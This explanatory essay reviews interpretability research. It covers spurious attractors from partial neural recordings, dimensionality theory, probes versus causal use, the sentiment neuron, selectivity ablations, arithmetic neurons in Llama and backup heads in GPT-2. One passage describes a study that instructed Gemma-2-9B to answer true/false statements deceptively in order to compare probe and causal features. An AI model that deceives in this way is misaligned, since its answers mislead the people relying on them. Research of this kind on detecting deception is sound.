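Their general formula for the student's connections after a very long recording, without regularisation, is:

Â = P B S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ)⁻¹

B is the teacher's connection matrix, S is the covariance of its neurons' activity, and P selects the recorded neurons. With one recorded neuron, the formula gives the student a self-connection equal to the covariance of the last two neurons divided by the variance of the last one. In suitable units, the variance is about √(D/π) for a chain of D neurons, and the covariance is 0.5 lower. For 500 neurons, the variance is 12.6 and the covariance is 12.1, so the student learns a self-connection of 0.96 and a timescale of about 25τ. The real neuron has no self-connection and a timescale of τ. For a chain of 10,000 neurons, the student's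 timescale would be about 113τ.

Qian and colleagues show that recording more neurons doesn't help if the number stays small compared with the length of the chain. As the chain gets longer, the student approaches a short chain whose first neuron never loses its activity. The student's largest eigenvalue approaches 1 and the rest approach 0, which is the signature of a line attractor.

### How general is the mistake?

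The mistake doesn't happen in every kind of network. Qian and colleagues prove that the student can't overestimate the longest timescale when the teacher's connections are symmetric, meaning that any two neurons affect each other equally. For a symmetric line attractor with the eigenvalues in the table and 5% of its neurons recorded, the student's longest timescale is at least about 30τ by their bound, and its second-longest is at most 1.25τ, so the student would still look like a line attractor.

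The problem arises in networks that briefly amplify or pass along activity without sustaining it. Qian and colleagues tested another such type, low-rank networks, whose connections respond to only a few patterns of activity. All the eigenvalues of these teachers were 0, but students fitted to 5% of the neurons had a line attractor in one case and a plane of nearly stable states in another. In nonlinear networks, four fitting methods produced students with the wrong attractors, including cycles that would repeat indefinitely. Adding 200 hidden neurons to a student to stand in for the missing ones didn't fix this.

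Recording every neuron may not remove the problem either. Researchers usually choose the smallest number of hidden variables that explains some fraction of the variance in the activity. For these integrators, that rule would select at most two, too few to form a long chain. The missing neurons and the preference for a simple student model therefore both bias the result away from a long chain.

These simulations use fairly simple networks, and Qian and colleagues describe them as proofs of concept, not estimates of how often the mistake happens. They don't show that any line attractor reported in a real brain is spurious. But if the student scores above 6 with both a line attractor and a chain, a high score is poor evidence for choosing between them.

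### How many neurons are enough?

There is also a good theoretical case for partial recording. Neuroscientists record hundreds of neurons in circuits of a million to a billion. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) estimate that closing this gap would take 100 to 200 years if recordings keep doubling in size every 7.4 years, as they have historically. They ask whether the results from so few neurons would change if researchers recorded many more.

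Their theory concerns the dimensionality of the activity. The state of M recorded neurons at any moment is a point in an M-dimensional space, and over time the point traces a path. The path often stays close to a space with far fewer dimensions, so a few fixed patterns, mixed in changing amounts, can reproduce most of the activity. Gao and colleagues surveyed 20 experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects, and found far fewer dimensions than recorded neurons in nearly all of them. One dataset had 12 dimensions for 993 units.

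They argue that the low number may result from the simplicity of the task. Suppose a monkey reaches for a target, and the researchers average the activity over many repeats. The reach takes a time T, and the pattern of activity needs a time τ to change appreciably. (This τ describes the whole population, unlike the leak in the integrators.) The path can turn into a new dimension only about once every τ, which limits the number of dimensions it can fill. Gao and colleagues call this limit the neural task complexity, or NTC:

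NTC = √(2/π) × T/τ

If the reach takes 600 milliseconds and τ is 100 milliseconds, the NTC is 0.8 × 6, or about 4.8. The averaged activity could then fill at most about five dimensions, however many neurons the researchers recorded. If the monkey also reaches in different directions, direction is a second task parameter, and the NTC becomes something like an area, with time and direction each measured by how far they must change before the activity changes.

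The second part of the theory gives the number of neurons needed to recover the path accurately:

neurons needed ∝ K × log(NTC)

K is the number of task parameters, which is 2 for reaches that vary in time and direction. The size of the whole circuit doesn't appear in the formula. Because of the logarithm, raising the NTC from 10 to 100 only doubles the number of neurons needed. Gao and colleagues confirmed predictions of the theory using recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys.

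The formula assumes that the path is randomly oriented relative to the individual neurons. Roughly, this means that every neuron carries a little of every dimension, so any small sample preserves the path's main shape. A code with a few dedicated neurons breaks this assumption. If only a handful of neurons carry one dimension, like the five dedicated units among 1,000 in the earlier example, a small sample will often miss them all, and the recording would look just as low-dimensional without them. Gao and colleagues' result therefore supports partial recording where the code is already known to be distributed, but it can't be used to show that the code is distributed.

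Another objection applies even when the population is well mixed. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) considers an idealised researcher who already knows the equations behind the activity and how each recorded neuron relates to them. It finds that this researcher's reconstruction is right on average, but that a single reconstruction from a very sparse sample can be far from the truth. Gao and colleagues also average away the differences between trials. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Surya Ganguli, who helped develop the theory, describes a formula that also accounts for the number of trials and how much they vary.

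### Does the dimensionality stop growing?

The theory predicts that the number of dimensions will level off as researchers record more neurons during the same simple task, but some of the largest recordings show no such limit. *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, by Manley, Demas and colleagues, reports that dimensionality kept growing with the number of neurons recorded across the mouse cortex. World Wide's *Information Capacity*, a page of seminar abstracts, describes recordings of 20,000 neurons in awake, behaving mice. The activity was high-dimensional, and its variance followed a power law, so each further dimension explained less than the one before, with no sharp point at which the rest became negligible.

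A power law can make the number of dimensions depend heavily on the number of neurons. Suppose N neurons give N dimensions and the nth dimension has a variance proportional to 1/n. Explaining 90% of the variance would then take about 470 dimensions with 1,000 neurons and about 3,760 with 10,000. The ten largest dimensions would still explain 39% of the variance in the smaller recording and 30% in the larger one. A partial recording could therefore identify the largest dimensions correctly but give a very poor estimate of how many there are.

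These results don't refute the theory, because its limit applies to averages over many repeats of a task. Viewing varied stimuli or moving about spontaneously also has a much higher NTC. A fair test would average over repeats of the same simple task and vary only the number of neurons recorded. The large recordings do show that recordings of a few hundred neurons haven't established low dimensionality as a general property of the cortex.

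### When the wiring is known

Researchers may be able to learn more from a few neurons if they also have the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. In Qian and colleagues' integrators, the full matrix of connection strengths would reveal the mechanism, since its largest eigenvalue is 0.999 in one network and 0 in the other. But a real connectome usually lacks some of this information, such as how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires.

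Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of which solutions remain possible once the wiring is known. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, an abstract of the work, describes a teacher and a student network with the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. The shared wiring was often not enough to make their activity match. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* summarizes the theory and reports that recordings from a small subset of neurons can resolve the ambiguity.

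Knowing a network's wiring leaves far fewer unknowns to infer from a partial recording. A network of 500 neurons has 250,000 possible connections, counting self-connections. If all of their strengths are known and each neuron has only, say, an unknown gain and an unknown threshold, 1,000 numbers remain to be found. A recording from one neuron also carries information about the neurons that influence it, and the wiring shows which ones those are. These advantages depend on an accurate connectome and roughly the right equations for the neurons. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used such a connectome of the fly's visual system in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*.

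Even incomplete information about the wiring can keep the student from learning feedback that doesn't exist. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish in which one population of neurons, called ePT, drives another, called lPT. A model given no wiring information mostly missed this influence and relied on feedback within lPT, much like the spurious autapse in the chain. A second model received a list of which connections exist from ePT to lPT, but not their strengths. It recovered which connections were excitatory and which inhibitory, and the pattern of their strengths. After a strong artificial disturbance to the activity, the second model also followed the true circuit closely, while the first produced oscillations absent from the true circuit.

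### The same shape from different causes

Gao and colleagues' theory is compatible with Qian and colleagues' warning. The activity of both integrators was close to low-dimensional, and a student model trained on 25 of the 500 neurons could reproduce their activity. A small sample could therefore recover the shape of the activity but not identify its cause, since either feedback or a chain could produce the same shape.

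Dimensionality alone is even less informative about what causes the activity. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) reports that networks with random connections can have the same dimensionality as real recordings, and calls for stronger experimental tests. The mechanism can also remain uncertain when no neurons are missing. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) fitted models to the input current and voltage of a single simulated neuron and tested whether they recovered its hidden variables and the rules governing them. It concludes that recovering the hidden state doesn't establish that a model has the right mechanism.

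Qian and colleagues consider direct perturbation the obvious way to test a proposed attractor. If an experimenter pushes the activity of a line attractor along its line, the change should last, while a push in another direction should fade quickly. In a chain, a push lasts longer the closer it is to the start, because the activity has more stages left to pass through. Experimenters can apply such pushes to living neurons with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off.

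Perturbations can also reveal that a student has the wrong mechanism even though it fits the recording well. Qian and colleagues cite optogenetic experiments in the monkey motor cortex, where students with unconstrained connections did not readily predict the response, while students with low-rank connections captured how quickly the activity recovered. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, likewise found that adding biological constraints to a fitted network improved its predictions under new conditions.

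It remains unclear how precisely an experimenter would have to aim the light to tell a line attractor from a functionally feedforward chain. Each stage of such a chain may be spread over the whole population, so perturbing an arbitrary group of neurons would excite many stages at once. Some of the effect could then persist in either network.

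## If a few units carry the information, does the model use them?

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network on as many inputs as they like, so they don't have to rely on a partial sample. But even a complete recording doesn't show whether the model uses the information its units carry. When researchers train a probe to tell whether a review is positive, they fit its weights separately from the model's, so the model's later layers may give no weight to the units the probe depends on.

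A toy model with three units shows two ways to go wrong. Let s be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let n be irrelevant noise, equally likely to be 2 or −2. The model doesn't use unit 3. It subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which leaves s, and outputs "positive" if the result is above zero.

| Unit | Activity | Best probe accuracy with one threshold on this unit | Model's accuracy with this unit set to zero |
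|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s + n | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | n | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | s | 100% | 100% |

Unit 3 predicts sentiment perfectly but has no effect on the answer. Unit 2 carries no information about sentiment on its own, but the model performs at chance without it. A probe trained on all three units, with a penalty on the total size of its weights, would put all its weight on unit 3.

Both mismatches occur in real networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes accurately read the count from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

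Researchers commonly used a probe to rank individual neurons by their relevance to a linguistic property, but *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that the information a model encodes is not the same as the information it uses. A neuron that responds to a property may even work against it. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) found 27,122 neurons whose activity differed between literary and AI-generated prose, and reports that removing them often improved the model's writing.

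### The sentiment neuron

The best-known claim about a single unit in a text model comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a recurrent network with a running state of 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from the network's final state, with a penalty that favoured using few units, and noticed that one unit stood out. A single threshold on this "sentiment neuron" classified 92.30% of a set of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

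The small difference may mean that this one unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment, as Radford and colleagues suggested. The difference would also be small if many other units carried the same information, because repeating information the classifier already has doesn't improve it much.

In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by deleting the neuron from the classifier's input and training the classifier again. They used the original model's weights and four sets of reviews:

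| Classifier's input | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron reduced performance by at most 0.66 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also suggest that the neuron hindered the classifier on SST, but the gain from deleting it there amounts to two of the 1,821 sentences in the standard test set. They then trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most did better than a classifier using only the sentiment neuron. This comparison favours the random sets, since a classifier with 100 inputs has many more weights to adjust than one with a single input, but it still shows that other neurons carry plenty of information about sentiment.

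None of this tests whether the language model uses the neuron. The model processed each review with the neuron working normally, and Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron's value only afterwards, from the classifier's input. Since the network is recurrent, some of the other neurons may have carried sentiment only because the sentiment neuron had passed it to them earlier in the review.

The evidence about the model's own output comes from the original paper, in which Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron's value while the model wrote. At 1 the model produced positive reviews, and at −1 it produced negative ones, although the negative ones sometimes included positive sentences. They printed samples but gave no count of how many reviews matched the setting. The samples suggest that the neuron can influence what the model writes, but they don't show how much the model depends on it in normal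 use. A direct test would hold the neuron at its average value while the model reads and writes, measure how much worse the model's predictions become in passages that express an opinion, and repeat this with other neurons for comparison.

### Random subsets of a layer

Experiments on large image networks gave results similar to those from the 100 random neurons. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) recorded the last layer before the output in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a linear probe for a new task on a random subset of that layer's neurons and compared it with a probe trained on the whole layer. They repeated this with five random subsets of each size.

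A random 20% of this layer in ResNet50, a standard image network, was enough to come within 5% of the whole layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes. Nanda and colleagues also measured how much of the layer they could discard and keep 90% of its accuracy. (If the whole layer scored 80%, for example, the subset would have to score 72%.)

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | Pets (37) | CIFAR100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
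|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

The fraction depends heavily on the task. For ResNet50, about 205 random neurons are enough for CIFAR10, but classifying the flowers takes about 1,640. It also depends on the width of the layer. When Nanda and colleagues trained a version of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in this layer, a probe needed more than 90% of them to come close to the full accuracy.

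Success with random subsets is good evidence that the information is spread out. If only five of the 2,048 neurons carried it, a random tenth of the layer would often miss all five, so some subsets would do well and others would fail. But in the experiments, probes on different random subsets of the same size had nearly the same accuracy. This doesn't prove that the code is distributed, because a local code with hundreds of copies of each dedicated unit would give the same result. Nanda and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Once a subset is larger than about 20% of the layer, a probe on it does about as well as a probe given the same number of principal components, the directions in which the layer's activity varies most. A large enough random subset therefore captures most of the variation that any set of that size could.

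But the test can't identify which neurons the network uses. Two subsets with no neurons in common can both pass, and the researchers train a new probe for each subset, whereas the network's own output layer has one fixed set of weights. The tasks are also new to the network. It has no output for the CIFAR10 classes until someone attaches a probe, so the original network has no behaviour in this experiment that a neuron could contribute to.

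Average accuracy can also hide large losses. As Nanda and colleagues dropped more neurons, a few classes suffered most of the damage.

### Do selective units matter more?

Whether selective units are important for a network's own task was the subject of a debate about image classifiers between 2018 and 2020. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit was:

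selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average across all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then ablated the units one at a time and checked whether ablating selective units hurt the network's performance more than ablating less selective ones.

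Deleting more selective units did not do more damage. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a network trained on CIFAR10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, though almost all of this effect came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading. They noted that a unit with a little information about every class scores low on their selectivity index, but they found similar results with a measure that counts such information.

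Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that ablating single units did cause damage, but that overall accuracy hid it. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Ablating that unit reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

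Zhou and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a good predictor of how much removing it reduced accuracy on its worst-affected class. The worst of hundreds of classes will always show some damage by chance, but two other results make chance an unlikely explanation. The worst-affected class usually matched what the unit responded to. Removing the five units most important to a class also lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

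Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that ablation can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units. They added a penalty on selectivity to the training objective. In one network trained on CIFAR10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. In another network, trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. They also checked that the networks had not moved the selectivity into combinations of units.

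This is strong evidence that image classifiers can work without selective units, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggested that studying selectivity in single neurons may mislead researchers. But the success of a network trained without selective units doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has. The bed unit is a clear case of a selective unit that a network did use. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective units helped networks learn during the first passes through the training data, so selectivity may be important at one stage and not at another.

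### Comparing readable features with causal ones

More recent studies rank the same units both by how much a probe depends on them and by how much the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". They used a probe to predict whether a statement is true from the model's activity, and split that activity into 16,384 SAE features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and separately by a gradient-based estimate of how strongly each one affected the model's margin between "True" and "False".

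The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. This is far more than the 0.61 expected by chance, but most of the probe's top features were still outside the model's top 100. Tiwari and colleagues then ablated the shared features, an equal number that ranked high only for the probe, and an equal number chosen at random. Averaged over five repetitions, ablating the shared features changed 10.5% of the answers, compared with 5.9% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for the random ones. In a single comparison, however, ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more, by 24% compared with 5% for the shared features.

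The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, since the probe-only features still changed about six times as many answers as random ones. The shared features also had an advantage because the researchers had chosen them partly for their estimated effect on the output. A feature can match the probe's direction perfectly and still have no effect if it is inactive on the inputs tested. Tiwari and colleagues closed much of the gap simply by taking activity into account in the probe's ranking. The 16 features they selected this way changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 whose directions matched best.

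*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found layers in two models trained on both images and text where information was readable but interventions had no effect. In Chameleon-7B, probes could distinguish spatial problems from logical ones at every layer, but interventions had an effect in only a few. In BAGEL, the information was readable in some layers, but changing the activity along a single direction in those layers had no effect.

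The BAGEL result is weaker evidence than it seems. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that removing one direction may leave the same information readable from others, so a model that still works after the ablation may still be using that information. The paper recommends training a new probe on the ablated activity to check that the information is gone. When its experiments erased the whole subspace that carried the information, no linear probe could recover it, and the models turned out to depend on that information.

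Donnelly and Roegiest's retrained classifier could still classify sentiment without the sentiment neuron. So even if ablating that neuron inside the model had no effect, the model might still be using sentiment information from elsewhere.

### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Some computations depend on a few units, and researchers can find those units by starting with interventions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that language models represent the months as points on a circle, and a probe could recover this circle at the position of the month's name. A natural guess is that the model finds the answer by moving six steps around the circle.

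Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds ordinary numbers instead. August is month 8, so to find the month six months later, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. They showed this by patching, or copying activity from one prompt into another. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and patching the other way typically made it answer 14 (sometimes 114) but never a month. The addition happens in the MLP of layer 18, at the last position in the prompt. Probes couldn't reliably find a circle of months at that position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

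To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues first located a small set of directions that carried the answer, using patching to confirm that changing them changed the model's output. They then looked for neurons in layer 18 that wrote mainly to those directions. Only 28 of its 14,336 MLP neurons passed their threshold. The table shows the model's accuracy on addition and on the three kinds of calendar and clock question, for offsets of up to one full cycle:

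| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons set to zero | All other MLP neurons in layer 18 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

This is much better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, because the outcome is the model's own answer and nobody trained a new classifier after the ablation. The tables don't include a comparison with 28 random neurons. But setting the other 14,308 to zero lowered the addition score by only about 8 points, so zeroing a random 28 of them would probably have little effect.

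The 28 neurons are not a complete list, even within the layer. Feucht and colleagues chose the threshold by eye, and most of the 8 points lost came from sums of large numbers, which suggests that they missed some neurons. The model still solved 24% of the additions without the 28, far more than chance, so other components can do some of the addition.

The number 28 applies to one step of the computation, with every other layer intact. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) looked for a circuit covering more of the computation in the closely related Llama3-8B. The circuit included the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer of the model's second half, roughly 2,300 in total, as well as attention heads and the first MLP.

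Even the 28 neurons use a distributed code for sums. They fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. The neurons that repeat every 10, for example, respond alike to 4, 14 and 24. Each neuron in a group shifts the model's activity in its own direction by a varying amount, and the combined shift indicates the answer modulo that group's period. The model needs several groups to identify 14. Two of the neurons respond only to whether the sum is odd or even, and when Feucht and colleagues set those two to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

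## What does ablating units one at a time miss?

Feucht and colleagues set their 28 arithmetic neurons to zero all at once. Researchers more commonly ablate one unit, record the damage, restore the unit and move on to the next, which produces a ranked list. Only if the effects of different units add up is it safe to conclude that the model relies on the units at the top and that those at the bottom do nothing. An example with two units shows what can happen when the effects don't add up.

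### Two units and three gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes circuits using three kinds of gate, which differ in how a unit combines its inputs. An OR gate gives its full output if either input is present, an AND gate gives it only if both are, and in an ADDER gate each input adds its own amount to the output.

The paper builds all three gates in a tiny transformer with two attention heads, A and B, whose outputs are fixed numbers. In the OR and AND gates, each head outputs 1. For OR, the next stage adds the two outputs and caps the sum at 1. For AND, it adds them, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with zero. In the ADDER gate, the heads output 1 and 1.5, and the next stage passes on their sum. The table shows how much the final output falls when one head or both are set to zero.

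| Gate | Intact output | Damage from ablating A | Damage from ablating B | Sum | Damage from ablating both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The last column is the interaction, the damage from ablating both heads minus the sum of the separate damages.

Ablating one head at a time fully captures the heads' contributions only in the ADDER gate. In the AND gate, removing either head eliminates the whole output, so adding the two effects counts the same loss twice, and the heads appear to account for 200% of the output. In the OR gate, removing either head alone changes nothing, so neither appears to do anything, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

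Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. When two stones hit a window at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, removing just one would not have prevented the break. Someone who looks for causes by asking "would this have happened without it?" will therefore conclude that neither stone was a cause. Ablating units one at a time applies the same test, so it can miss units that are each sufficient for the same output.

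Real units rarely form perfect gates, so the interaction is a matter of degree, and it also depends on the scale used to measure the damage. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and two units each add 3 to a margin that would otherwise be 0. Ablating one lowers the margin from 6 to 3 and ablating both lowers it to 0, so their effects add exactly. But ablating either one lowers the probability of the right answer from 99.8% to 95.3%, a drop of about 4.5 points, while ablating both lowers it to 50%, a drop of about 50 points. Measured in probability, the pair looks much more like an OR gate. A claim that two units back each other up should therefore include the scale.

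### Corrupting and restoring

An experimenter can also start with a run that fails and restore one unit at a time. The sentence about Mary and John should end with "Mary", but replacing the second "John" with "Alice" gives a corrupted prompt in which no name is repeated, so nothing singles out Mary as the answer. The experimenter can then patch in either direction, copying one unit's value from the corrupted run into the clean run or from the clean run into the corrupted one.

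*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves that corrupting a clean run recovers every input to an AND or ADDER gate but not every input to an OR gate, and that restoring a corrupted run recovers every input to an OR or ADDER gate but not every input to an AND gate. In the toy OR gate, corrupting one input leaves the output at 1, so only restoring an input, which raises the output from 0 to 1, shows its effect. In the toy AND gate, restoring one input leaves the output at 0, so only corrupting an input, which lowers the output to 0, shows its effect.

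An experimenter who uses both corruption and restoration can therefore sort connections by gate type. Connections that appear only under corruption belong to AND gates, those that appear only under restoration belong to OR gates, and those that appear under both belong to ADDER gates. Most circuit-finding methods use only corruption. Some permanently remove each connection that seems useless, so they keep only one input of an OR gate, and the search order determines which one. Gradient-based attribution can miss both inputs, because it estimates the effect of each while the other is still working.

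The way researchers score circuits makes this worse, because rewarding high faithfulness and small size favors circuits that leave out alternatives. One input to an OR gate is enough to produce the output, so the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains only one input from each gate, while the smallest circuit with the best completeness score contains all of them.

In GPT-2 small, the sorted connections behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Removing one connection to an OR gate had little effect. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. The inputs to OR gates nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as several heads that all signal the repeated name, while AND gates usually combined inputs from heads with different functions.

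The sorting isn't fully reliable. If the corrupting search returns many more connections than the restoring search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the larger set and look like AND connections. The paper handles this by keeping the two sets equal in size, which is a methodological assumption rather than a fact about the model.

The proof also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the model's output. Suppose an answer requires unit C and either unit A or unit B. Corrupting A changes nothing because B still works, and restoring A alone changes nothing because C is still missing, so both procedures miss A.

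### Eleven heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied example of this problem in a real language model is the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues found three attention heads, which they called name movers, that attend to the name that occurs only once and copy it to the output. They also found eight backup name movers that take over the copying when the main three are ablated.

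Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much each group contributes. They set heads to zero on prompts built from a single sentence template, and the intact model had a margin of 2.57. (The margin of 3.56 in the original study came from 15 templates, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.)

| Heads set to zero | Sum of their separate effects | Effect of ablating them together | Interaction |
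|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Someone who ablated only the three name movers would conclude that they provide about 11% of the margin. Ablating them together would seem to confirm this, since the joint effect almost equals the sum of the individual effects. The large interaction is between the two groups, so it only appears when the experimenter ablates heads from both. Additive effects among the units in a suspected circuit therefore don't rule out a backup elsewhere.

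Gong and colleagues also estimated what each group of heads writes directly to the output. In the intact model, the name movers contributed 2.52 to the margin and the backups 0.57, while the other 133 heads together subtracted 0.77. With the name movers removed, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other heads together added 0.39.

The eight documented backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.16, so the backups supplied only about half of the compensation. Part of the rest may come from two heads that Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to. If the main heads no longer write "Mary" strongly, these heads may suppress it less. Even with all 11 heads ablated, about half of the original margin remained.

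To test whether the backups' change in behaviour matters, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by another 0.57. The backups' response was also gradual. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of 25%, the size of the backups' output rose at every step, by 15% in total.

### Searching for backups

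Conditional co-ablation is a method for finding such units. The researcher only has to supply a main set S, such as the three name movers. The method then measures how much damage ablating each remaining unit causes, first with S working and then with S removed. It ranks the units by how much the damage grows, largest increase first.

The simplest version would measure damage by the margin. In the earlier example of units A and B, ablating B cost nothing while A worked and 3.3 once A was gone, so B would score 3.3. Gong and colleagues instead measure the change across the model's whole vocabulary. If ablating a unit changes the model's score for token i by vᵢ, and the intact model gives that token probability pᵢ, then

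size(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any change that is equal for all tokens, since this would not affect their probabilities. The result is averaged over prompts, and the score for unit u is

score(u) = size(effect of u with S removed) − size(effect of u with S present)

The change in a unit's effect also includes interactions among more than two units. Suppose any one of three units is enough to produce an output. Ablating any one or two of them leaves the output intact, so a study of every pair would find no interaction. But if the researcher removes two as the main set S, ablating the third destroys the output. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a unit's effect equals the sum of its interactions of every order with members of S. For GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 evaluations to score the 141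 remaining heads, while testing each of them against each name mover separately takes 567.

They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit in the intact model. In their example, the strength of the answer is

q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 if the main set works and 0 if it has been removed, and b is the backup's activity, which is normally 1. Another unit, n, also has an activity of 1 but isn't connected to the answer. With the main set working, the strength is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b or n therefore has no effect, and the slope of the output with respect to either is zero. Once the main set is gone, the strength equals b, so ablating b destroys the answer while ablating n still does nothing. No score based on each unit's activity, slope and single-ablation effect in the intact model could have told them apart.

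The proof covers only these three measurements of individual units. Other evidence from the intact model can help, as it did in GPT-2 small. Heads there were often backups if their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers, or if they attended strongly to the right name. Using these clues requires knowing which heads are the main ones or what they do.

### How well does the search work?

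Gong and colleagues tested the ranking by checking where it placed the eight documented backups. They summarised this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also added each method's top eight heads to a circuit that contained the name movers but not the backups. They measured incompleteness as the difference between how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers. Incompleteness was 0.47 before they added any heads.

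| Ranking method | AUC | Documented backups in the top 8 | Incompleteness after adding the top 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Best attribution score in the intact model | 0.665 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Ablation effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Activity correlated with the name movers | 0.93 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 4 | 0.24 |

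The comparison between 0.665 and 0.941 is good evidence that a unit's change in effect reveals backups that ordinary attribution misses. The top of the list is less impressive, with only half of the documented backups in the top eight and six in the top 20.

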